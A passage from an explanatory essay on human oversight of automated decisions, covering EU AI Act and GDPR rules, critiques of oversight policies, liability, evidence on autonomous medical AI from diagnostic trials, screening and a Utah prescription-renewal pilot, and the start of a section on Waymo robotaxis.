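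### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has specific requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, a provider has to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column suggests how a hospital or lender could check that they can:

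| What overseers must be able to do | How to check |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | See whether they catch planted errors of the kinds the provider warned about |
| Remain aware of automation bias | See whether they make more mistakes with wrong advice than with none |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask them what a given score means for a patient or applicant |
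| Disregard, override or reverse the output | See whether their overrides take effect in time |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Hold unannounced drills |

The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is the hardest to enforce. A regulator can check that a provider has printed a warning, but not whether a tired radiologist remembers it. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since it didn't help Skitka's students notice unannounced events.

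*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn of automation bias, but a hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads. Article 26 does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a hospital could formally meet that requirement and still give those people too little time.

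Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can exempt the police and border authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. If each reviewer accepted 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 9 per cent would get past both. If the same resemblance misled both reviewers, the figure could be close to 30 per cent, and the second would catch few of the false matches the first accepted.

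None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The deadline for credit scoring, among other uses, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the requirements because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

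The requirements apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender could therefore keep using 2027 credit-scoring software for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design did not change significantly.

### When a score counts as the decision

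Article 22 of another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

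Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might be able to avoid it by adding a person who nearly always follows the machine. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited a similar way of avoiding the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman whose loan application the lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied a probability.

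The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also feared a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

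The judgment doesn't set a percentage above which a lender draws strongly on a score, and a high agreement rate isn't enough to show that it does. A lender could test how much its officers rely on the score by giving them copies of the same 100 old applications and changing only the score, so that half the officers see a good score and half see a poor one. If they approve 85 per cent with the good score and 15 per cent with the poor one, the score largely determines the decision. If they approve 55 and 45 per cent, they are relying mostly on other information.

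Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected in March 2026 that a proposed amendment would no longer treat the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating changes to the GDPR in May. The existing article applies until an amendment takes effect, so a lender should check the current version before it designs its review.

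### Whether oversight rules make systems safer

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that such rules can do harm. His argument has four premises:

1. Policies allow governments to use algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
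3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition still reassures officials and the public, and lets agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

If these are right, the rules legitimise faulty algorithms without making them safer.

The evidence strongly supports the third premise as a claim about averages. But Vaccaro et al. and Agarwal et al. both found conditions in which people improved on the AI's decisions. Green's evidence therefore justifies testing overseers before relying on them, but not assuming that they will always fail.

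The fourth premise has less direct support. Studies show that an overseer can take some of the blame for a mistake, but not that an agency would have rejected the algorithm without an overseer. Researchers could test this by asking officials to consider the same faulty algorithm with and without a promise of human review. If 60 per cent approved it with the promise and 30 per cent without, the promise would be legitimising the algorithm.

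Defenders of oversight can also reject the second premise, because oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Suppose software denies a woman's disability benefit after misreading a form. She needs to be able to object to someone who can reverse the decision, which lawyers call contestability. She may feel that respect for her dignity requires a person to consider her case and explain the result, even if the result stays the same. She may also want an official to be accountable for the decision.

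These are good reasons to involve people, but they don't justify a hurried check of every output. If an agency has 50 hours to review 1,000 refusals, it can spend three minutes on each. If 50 people appeal, it could give each of them an hour, though it would still need to check a sample of the other refusals. An official who signs a refusal without reading the file shows the applicant little respect, and blaming that official for a system someone else chose doesn't make the agency more accountable.

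Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then obtain democratic approval before adopting it. This would make the people who choose the system responsible for it. But the process takes time, and existing decisions may be worse than the algorithm's. If an agency makes 200 wrong decisions a month and an algorithm with tested oversight would reduce that to 120, a six-month approval process would lead to 480 avoidable errors. A short trial on a small share of cases could prevent some of these errors while producing the evidence Green asks for.

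### Who should answer under each arrangement

Liability law differs between countries, and a contract between a hospital and a software company usually can't take away a patient's right to sue. It can still settle which of them finally pays. A sensible principle is that people should answer for the errors they had a fair chance to prevent:

| Arrangement | Who should normally answer |
|---|---|
| The person alone | The person and her employer |
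| The person advised by a machine | The person for advice she could have checked; the maker for faults she couldn't detect |
| The machine with a person able to override it | The person for errors she had time to stop; the maker or her employer for the rest |
| The machine alone | The maker for defects; the organisation for using it on unsuitable cases |
| Cases split between them | As above for whoever decided the case; whoever set the rule, if it sent the case to the wrong party |

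If an employer caused an error by giving its staff too little time, training or authority, the employer should answer for it instead of the staff. A hospital may also want to compensate an injured patient first and recover the software maker's share later, so the patient doesn't have to wait while the hospital and the maker argue about a fault in the software.

Nyilasy and colleagues recommend documenting who has authority to override the AI, how employees can pass a case to someone senior, and whether they must follow the AI's advice. This protects employees from being held responsible for more than they control. The documents should also name the manager who chose the system and set the workload, because otherwise an investigation will find only the reviewer's name on the decision.

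### Evidence that a reviewer had real control

A radiologist's signature shows that she approved the software's answer, but not that she could have known it was wrong. To judge that, the hospital needs to know what was on her screen, how long she had, how many scans were waiting and whether an override would have taken effect before treatment began. It should record these details automatically, because people's memories of a decision change once they know how it turned out.

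The hospital can then give the same scan to other radiologists with the same information and workload. It should mix the scan with ordinary ones, because people who know that a case led to a lawsuit will look harder. If 18 of 20 colleagues catch the error, the radiologist probably had a fair chance to catch it, and the hospital can reasonably ask why she didn't. If only two catch it, her mistake is weak evidence that she was careless. The hospital should then stop counting human review as a safeguard against that kind of error, and either ask the maker to fix the software or send such scans for another test.

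## Medicine: diagnosis, screening and treatment

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say that AI should support doctors, not replace their decisions. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla disagree in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI alone may soon give better care than a doctor who uses AI, and that keeping a doctor in charge would then make care worse.

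### The argument for AI without a doctor

The essay's argument has three premises:

1. Large language models already match or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because the models are improving quickly while physicians who rely on them may lose skills.
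3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI.

If these are right, AI alone will give better care in the five tasks than physicians will, whether or not they use AI. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from difficult written cases. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), ChatGPT o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset. In 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians and spent 19 per cent less on tests. But those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison exaggerates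 the system's lead over doctors in normal practice.

Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that an AI system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, made the best treatment recommendation in 77.1 per cent of 461 real patient cases, compared with 67.1 per cent for physicians. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study, saying that the patients had simple complaints, that the AI gave no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases, and that the physicians who judged the answers knew where they came from. A system that gives no recommendation in a fifth of simple cases might be useful with a deferral rule, but it isn't ready to replace physicians.

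Emanuel and colleagues base the third premise on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and Liu and colleagues' review of clinical studies. They also cite chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone were better than the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board and the result of every game, while a diagnostic system has only what somebody recorded about the patient and may never get feedback on whether its diagnosis was right.

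In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), an interview, Emanuel supports the same premise with the example of an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. By the team-accuracy formula, for review to improve accuracy, a doctor would have to be more than 999 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one, which is unrealistic. If the AI were right 60 per cent of the time, as ChatGPT o3 was on the complex cases, she would have to be only more than 1.5 times as likely. The argument against review is therefore strongest for routine decisions that AI almost always gets right, and weaker for the hard diagnoses behind the essay's most striking results.

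According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think radiologists and AI still work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. This fits the third premise, which applies only where AI is clearly better.

Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile article in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend.

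These interests are a reason to look at how the authors chose their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. The authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on a trial of GPT-4, which is also out of date. They could answer that if an old model beat physicians, a newer one should too. That answer supports the first premise but not the third, because a trial of an old model can't show how well physicians would work with a newer one.

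### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report that trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and the rest had only those references. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

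| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with normal references | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, physicians with access to GPT-4 did two percentage points better than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this result is compatible with a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone did 16 points better than the physicians without it, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30) because GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each.

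Emanuel and colleagues treat the gap between 92 and 76 per cent as evidence that physicians make AI worse. The physicians may have seen GPT-4's good answers and rejected them, or they may never have seen them, and the trial didn't measure which happened. They may not have seen them because GPT-4 received the full case and instructions refined by the researchers when it worked alone, whereas the physicians had a chat window and could ask it whatever they liked.

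The difference matters because a hospital could solve the second problem by automatically sending the whole case to the AI. Everett and colleagues later did this in their trial, and the physicians did not score significantly below the AI alone. So at least part of the loss in the earlier trial may have come from how the physicians used the chatbot.

Goh and colleagues say that their results don't justify using GPT-4 without a physician. In their study, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians had already collected the facts of each case. A doctor who chooses which of a patient's complaints to write down has done some of the diagnosis before the AI starts.

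### Emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used less tidy material in one of their six experiments. They took the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians for possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the answers, and could seldom tell which came from AI. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

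| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to the hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Science published a revised version in 2026. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the revision covers 76 cases, and the figures on arrival are 67.1 per cent for o1 and 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the physicians.

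o1's lead was largest when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted, it was right in only three more cases than the better physician. The comparison included only two physicians, so we can't tell how o1 would perform against emergency doctors in general. No physician worked with o1, so the experiment is relevant to the first premise of the JAMA essay but not to the third.

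Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the study's task was to give a second opinion, not to make real-time decisions about a patient. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and whether to admit a patient, and they can sometimes do so without knowing the exact diagnosis. A better list of diagnoses helps a patient most when it changes one of those decisions.

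The other experiments used written cases and had mixed results. On five cases about managing a patient, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, had a median score of 86 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for physicians who had used GPT-4 and 34 per cent for physicians without it. On Goh and colleagues' six cases, it scored 97 per cent, but its lead over physicians without AI could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many of the diagnoses that are most harmful to miss were on each list, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than physicians.

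### Simulated consultations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) holds typed conversations with patients. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rating the transcripts judged that AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for primary care physicians. For taking a medical history, the figures were 85 and 50 per cent. *Beyond autonomy* notes that AMIE had unlimited time and no real patients, and that everyone communicated by text. Typing puts doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally learn a lot from a patient's appearance and voice.

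A later version of AMIE also plans treatment over several visits. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol describes a study in which actors played 100 patients over three visits each, and physicians compared AMIE's plans with those of 21 primary care doctors. AMIE's plans were at least as good overall. Its treatment instructions were precise 95 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the doctors. One doctor wrote only that the patient should have an antibiotic, while AMIE's plan specified the drug, dose and duration and included a check for a penicillin allergy.

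AMIE also followed guidelines more closely, but Topol doubts that this always helps. Guidelines suit most patients, and often rest on experts' opinions rather than trials. A doctor who departs from them because an elderly patient can't tolerate a drug is giving good care, but would score lower.

Topol also describes MIRA, a system that worked through 500 emergency cases by questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and choosing treatments. It made the right diagnosis in 87.8 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent for four physicians. The cases covered only eight conditions, whereas doctors in a real emergency department don't know in advance that a patient has one of those eight.

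All the models in these studies are out of date. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1, the later version of AMIE used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and MIRA used GPT-4o. OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Newer models would probably score higher on the same cases, but they could still fail when a record is wrong or a patient leaves something out, which simulated cases seldom test.

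A model can also do well on difficult diagnoses but badly on simpler questions of safety, so a hospital that plans to use AI for triage should test it on triage. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of true emergencies.

### Whether better answers make patients healthier

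In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that the JAMA essay confuses the process of care with its outcome. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, and have often found that improving them did not improve patients' health. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which clinicians supported by a language model documented their diagnoses and treatment plans better than clinicians without it, but their treatments failed just as often.

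In an invented example, AI corrects 80 wrong diagnoses among 1,000 patients. Forty of the 80 would have received the same treatment anyway, 20 recover without treatment, and ten can't afford the drug, so only the remaining ten benefit. If treatment would otherwise have failed for 100 of the 1,000, the failure rate falls from 10 to 9 per cent. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would probably not detect that difference.

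The Kenyan result is therefore a good reason not to assume that better answers benefit patients, but it doesn't prove that they never do. Emanuel and colleagues could say that AI alone would have done better, and the trial can't settle this because it tested clinicians working with AI, not AI alone.

In a small randomised trial from 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. The AI may have helped mainly because it was available every day, rather than because it judged doses better than a doctor. Daily help is an advantage for the patient, but a nurse who phoned every day might achieve the same result.

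### What physicians can contribute

*Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians first listed possible diagnoses without help, and their accuracy improved when they revised their lists after seeing the best model's. When the researchers gave the physicians' original lists to the models, the models ranked the right diagnosis first more often.

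The models improved consistently when they received the pooled lists of several physicians, while a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes made the answer worse. This suggests that physicians can add something to a strong model, but it doesn't support giving them the final say, because they supplied information and the model gave the final answer. A hospital could use this arrangement for a few puzzling patients, but using it for every patient would be expensive because each case takes the time of several doctors.

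The AMA's objection is broader. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether a patient with chest pain would want treatment from a language model, and says that performing a diagnostic task is not the same as practising medicine. In its new framework, the AMA says that physicians remain responsible for weighing competing risks and for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. For example, a patient with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, which could leave him incontinent, and waiting, which could let the cancer spread. The better choice depends on which risk he would rather take, and a model's accuracy score doesn't measure that.

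The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome too. Its argument is convincing for decisions that depend on what the patient values, but a hospital could accept it and still let software adjust insulin doses. Prasad also questions how much of a doctor's work is comforting people, and whether a specialist needs to do it. An oncologist may spend only about 5 per cent of the week talking about end-of-life care, and a nurse with a good bedside manner could have some of those conversations.

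Some doctors also object that supervising AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, as Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop*. For example, an endocrinologist may judge a thyroid nodule harmless when the software marks it highly suspicious. If she accepts the software's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and take the risk that the software was right. Her easiest course is to order the biopsy, even when she is confident the patient doesn't need one.

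### Mammograms and other screening

Nearly all people in a screening programme are healthy, and the task varies little between them, so researchers can count errors over many thousands of images. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), Topol calls better interpretation of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and notes that randomised trials support it.

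The best known of these trials is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to a new arrangement in which software estimated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. Radiologists in the new arrangement found more cancers with far fewer readings.

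Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. The latest results, from January 2026, show that interval cancers were no more common with AI than with standard reading. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die with AI screening.

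The saving in work comes from the large number of low-risk mammograms. If 10,000 women attend screening and two radiologists read every mammogram, they do 20,000 readings. If nine in ten mammograms need only one radiologist, the total falls to 11,000.

Whether software can safely replace the second radiologist depends on which cancers it finds, as well as on how many. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 women have cancer, that the first radiologist misses 200 of them, and that a woman returns for tests if either reader is suspicious:

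| Second reader | Cancers found in all | Found among the 200 that the first radiologist missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 800 | 80 | 120 |
| Software A | 850 | 70 | 130 |
| Software B | 800 | 110 | 90 |

Software A finds the most cancers by itself but adds the least to a radiologist's reading, because it tends to miss the same cancers she does. Software B adds more because it makes different mistakes. This comparison assumes that the radiologist doesn't see the software's answer. If she felt reassured when software B marked nothing, and so missed 30 more of the cancers it had not marked, together they would miss 120, and the advantage over a second radiologist would disappear. The programme should compare false alarms in the same way, since flagging more women also means more tests for healthy women.

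MASAI doesn't show that software can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read each of them. A screening programme could try this first on the images at lowest risk. If one in 5,000 of these contains a cancer and a radiologist finds half of the cancers, she has to read 10,000 images on average to find one. She might save more lives by spending that time on other work.

Radiologists disagree about whether AI can interpret chest X-rays autonomously. In a poll reported in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 31.6 per cent of respondents sided with the radiologist Saurabh Jha, who thinks it can. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey reports that Jha compares these readings with white blood cell counts, which a pathologist doesn't check before they go out. The comparison has a weakness, because laboratories regularly test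 their analysers on samples with known values. A hospital that stopped checking X-ray reports would need an equivalent test, such as one using old X-rays with known diagnoses.

Carey also reports that Eun Kyoung Hong, another radiologist, would accept autonomous reading only with no hallucinations at all, consistent performance across all findings, and clear rules. The first condition is too strict, since radiologists also make mistakes. A limit on how often the software misses each serious finding would be more useful. Consistency matters more, because software that is excellent at finding fluid in the lungs may be poor at finding a small tumour on the same image.

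### Systems that may already act alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for this damage. A clinic worker takes the photographs, and the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening them again in a year, without anyone having to interpret the images first.

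The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the software doesn't look for other eye problems. In the trial before its authorisation, it found most, but not all, of the patients who needed referral. A false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary appointment, because a specialist examines the patient before any treatment. A missed case is more serious, though another screening a year later may detect it.

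Autonomous screening can find more cases of a disease even if specialists are more accurate, because more patients may get tested. Suppose 100 patients have the disease. A specialist would detect 95 per cent of the cases they examine, but only 60 of the patients attend the appointment, so the specialist finds 57. Software that detects 85 per cent finds 85 if all the patients are tested at their normal clinic, though those patients still have to see a specialist for treatment.

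Utah is running a pilot with the company Doctronic that lets AI renew prescriptions a licensed provider has already written. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients choose a drug and answer questions about their health. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without their review. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system and charges $4 per renewal.

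The results so far come from the phase in which physicians still review every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the figures for the first five months. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
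| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed that this was right | 193 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Thought it too cautious | 87 |

Without review, the 65 renewals would have gone to a pharmacy before anyone obtained the information the physician wanted. We don't know how many patients this would have harmed. High agreement doesn't prove safety either, because the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might never have heard about it. The state could have some patients speak to a physician who hasn't seen the AI's notes, and compare the two decisions.

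Even 250 correct prescriptions in a class couldn't rule out an error rate of 1.2 per cent. The company's own evidence is that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, which is a different task.

Doctors in Utah have objected strongly to the pilot. The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the pilot had started, and in April it asked the state to suspend it. The board argues that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects, which a quick approval would miss. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board still wanted the pilot halted. State officials had waived legal requirements to run it. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

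Both sides need to compare the pilot with how patients renew prescriptions now. If doctors usually approve renewals in a few seconds without asking about side effects, the AI's questions may be an improvement. Some patients also stop taking their medicine because they can't get an appointment. The state should therefore count missed doses and hospital visits among patients who use the AI and among similar patients who don't.

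### What patients and doctors want

Longoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that many patients would resist AI that replaced their doctor. Participants were less willing to use an automated provider than a human one, and would pay less for it. They also gave less weight to differences in accuracy when one of the providers was automated. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, or when participants were considering care for someone else.

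Patients may feel differently about an actual conversation with an AI. Topol says the actors in AMIE's simulated visits clearly preferred it to the doctors, but the actors weren't ill and AMIE was under no time pressure. Emanuel accepts that the public will be less forgiving of a death caused by AI than of one caused by a doctor. A hospital could find out what its own patients want by offering some of them a choice between an AI appointment today and a doctor's appointment in three weeks.

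Doctors like using AI more than they like the idea of it working alone. In an AMA survey from March 2026, 81 per cent said they used it in their work, for tasks such as documenting conversations and finding research. Using AI for these tasks saves time and leaves the doctor in charge, so the figure is weak evidence about whether doctors would accept autonomous diagnosis.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

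Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel proposed a way to regulate such systems in JAMA in April 2026. The article's opening, reprinted in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), defines autonomous clinical AI as agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about where medicine is heading. Wachter has argued that the best care will come from doctors with AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They can still agree on licensing without settling whether doctors with AI or AI alone will be better in 2030.

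Bergman explains the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. The AI takes the exams that US doctors take, and has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works under supervision in a clinic, as newly qualified doctors do, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting. In a rural clinic, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
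4. The licence expires after a year or two, and regulators monitor the AI in the meantime.

Congress would create a federal office to issue the licences, and developers' fees would pay for it. States would keep control of matters such as supervision and insurance coverage.

A licence like a doctor's suits general-purpose AI better than the FDA's normal approach does. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), an earlier proposal for licensing, notes that most of the more than 1,000 AI tools cleared by the FDA do one narrow task, while a language model can attempt almost any task. But the comparison with doctors has limits, because a doctor's exam doesn't have to test what she has learned from years with patients. A model can pass the same exam without that experience, such as dealing with a frightened patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

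A developer can update a model overnight, much faster than a doctor's abilities change, so regulators would have to decide which updates to a licensed model require a new test. A fault in the model could also affect every clinic that uses it on the same day, rather than only one doctor's patients, so the supervised period should be longer than a doctor would need. To be reasonably confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding one.

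The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the advocacy group Cicero Institute, would license AI faster. It would set a 90-day deadline for deciding on a complete application, allow provisional licences for two years, and give licensed AI broad authority to practise instead of a narrow list of tasks. Patients would have a right to know when AI is treating them. A short deadline is reasonable for checking documents, but a regulator shouldn't grant broad authority until the AI has treated enough patients under supervision.

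### Which decisions to hand over

For now, the evidence supports different arrangements for different tasks:

| Decision | Reasonable arrangement today | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Software alone, within its authorised limits | Whether more patients get treatment and keep their sight |
| Adjusting insulin | Software within limits set by a clinician, with alerts for dangerous readings | Larger trials that count episodes of low blood sugar |
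| Renewing routine prescriptions | AI recommends and a clinician approves | Harm to patients compared with normal renewals |
| Reading mammograms | Software with one radiologist, or two if the risk is high | Effects on deaths, and whether a radiologist helps with the lowest-risk images |
| Reading chest X-rays | A radiologist with software | Miss rates for each serious finding |
| Taking a history | AI asks first, then the doctor follows up | Results with real patients, including those who find it hard to describe their symptoms |
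| Diagnosing complex cases | Doctor and AI give separate opinions before the doctor decides | Patients' outcomes under the doctor alone, AI alone and both |
| Emergency triage | A clinician decides, and AI may raise the urgency but not lower it | How often AI misses real emergencies |
| Choosing between treatments with serious trade-offs | The patient decides with a doctor, and AI supplies information | Whether patients end up with treatment that fits their wishes |

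The triage rule lets AI flag patients whose condition a nurse has underestimated, but does not let it send home a patient the nurse was worried about. The rule will also cause some false alarms, so the hospital should limit how many patients the AI can flag each day.

Topol wants randomised trials that compare patient outcomes under AI alone, clinicians alone and both together. He expects them to take a long time, because they are expensive and the models keep changing. A hospital could start with decisions where an error does little harm and shows up quickly, such as adjusting a blood pressure drug for patients who measure their pressure at home. It would know within weeks which group had better blood pressure, and could repeat the trial when the model changed.

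## Driving: robotaxis and supervised cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers through several US cities with nobody at the wheel. Millions of people own cars that steer and brake by themselves but need a driver to watch the road. The evidence that automation improves safety is much stronger for Waymo's driverless cars than for these supervised cars.

### Who watches and who takes over

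SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how the car and its driver share the work. A higher level doesn't mean that the car drives better.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the car can't cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, whether or not the car gives a warning |
| 3 | The car, in conditions its maker specifies | The driver, when the car asks |
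| 4 | The car, in conditions its maker specifies | Nobody: the car has to stop safely by itself |
| 5 | The car, everywhere | Nobody |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), as sold to car owners, is Level 2 despite its name, so the machine drives and the owner can override it. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, where the machine drives alone. A Level 3 car uses a kind of deferral, in which the machine hands control to a person who may have been reading a book.

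### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The published reductions imply roughly these counts:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
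|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles. Their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

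The human benchmark takes four steps to build:

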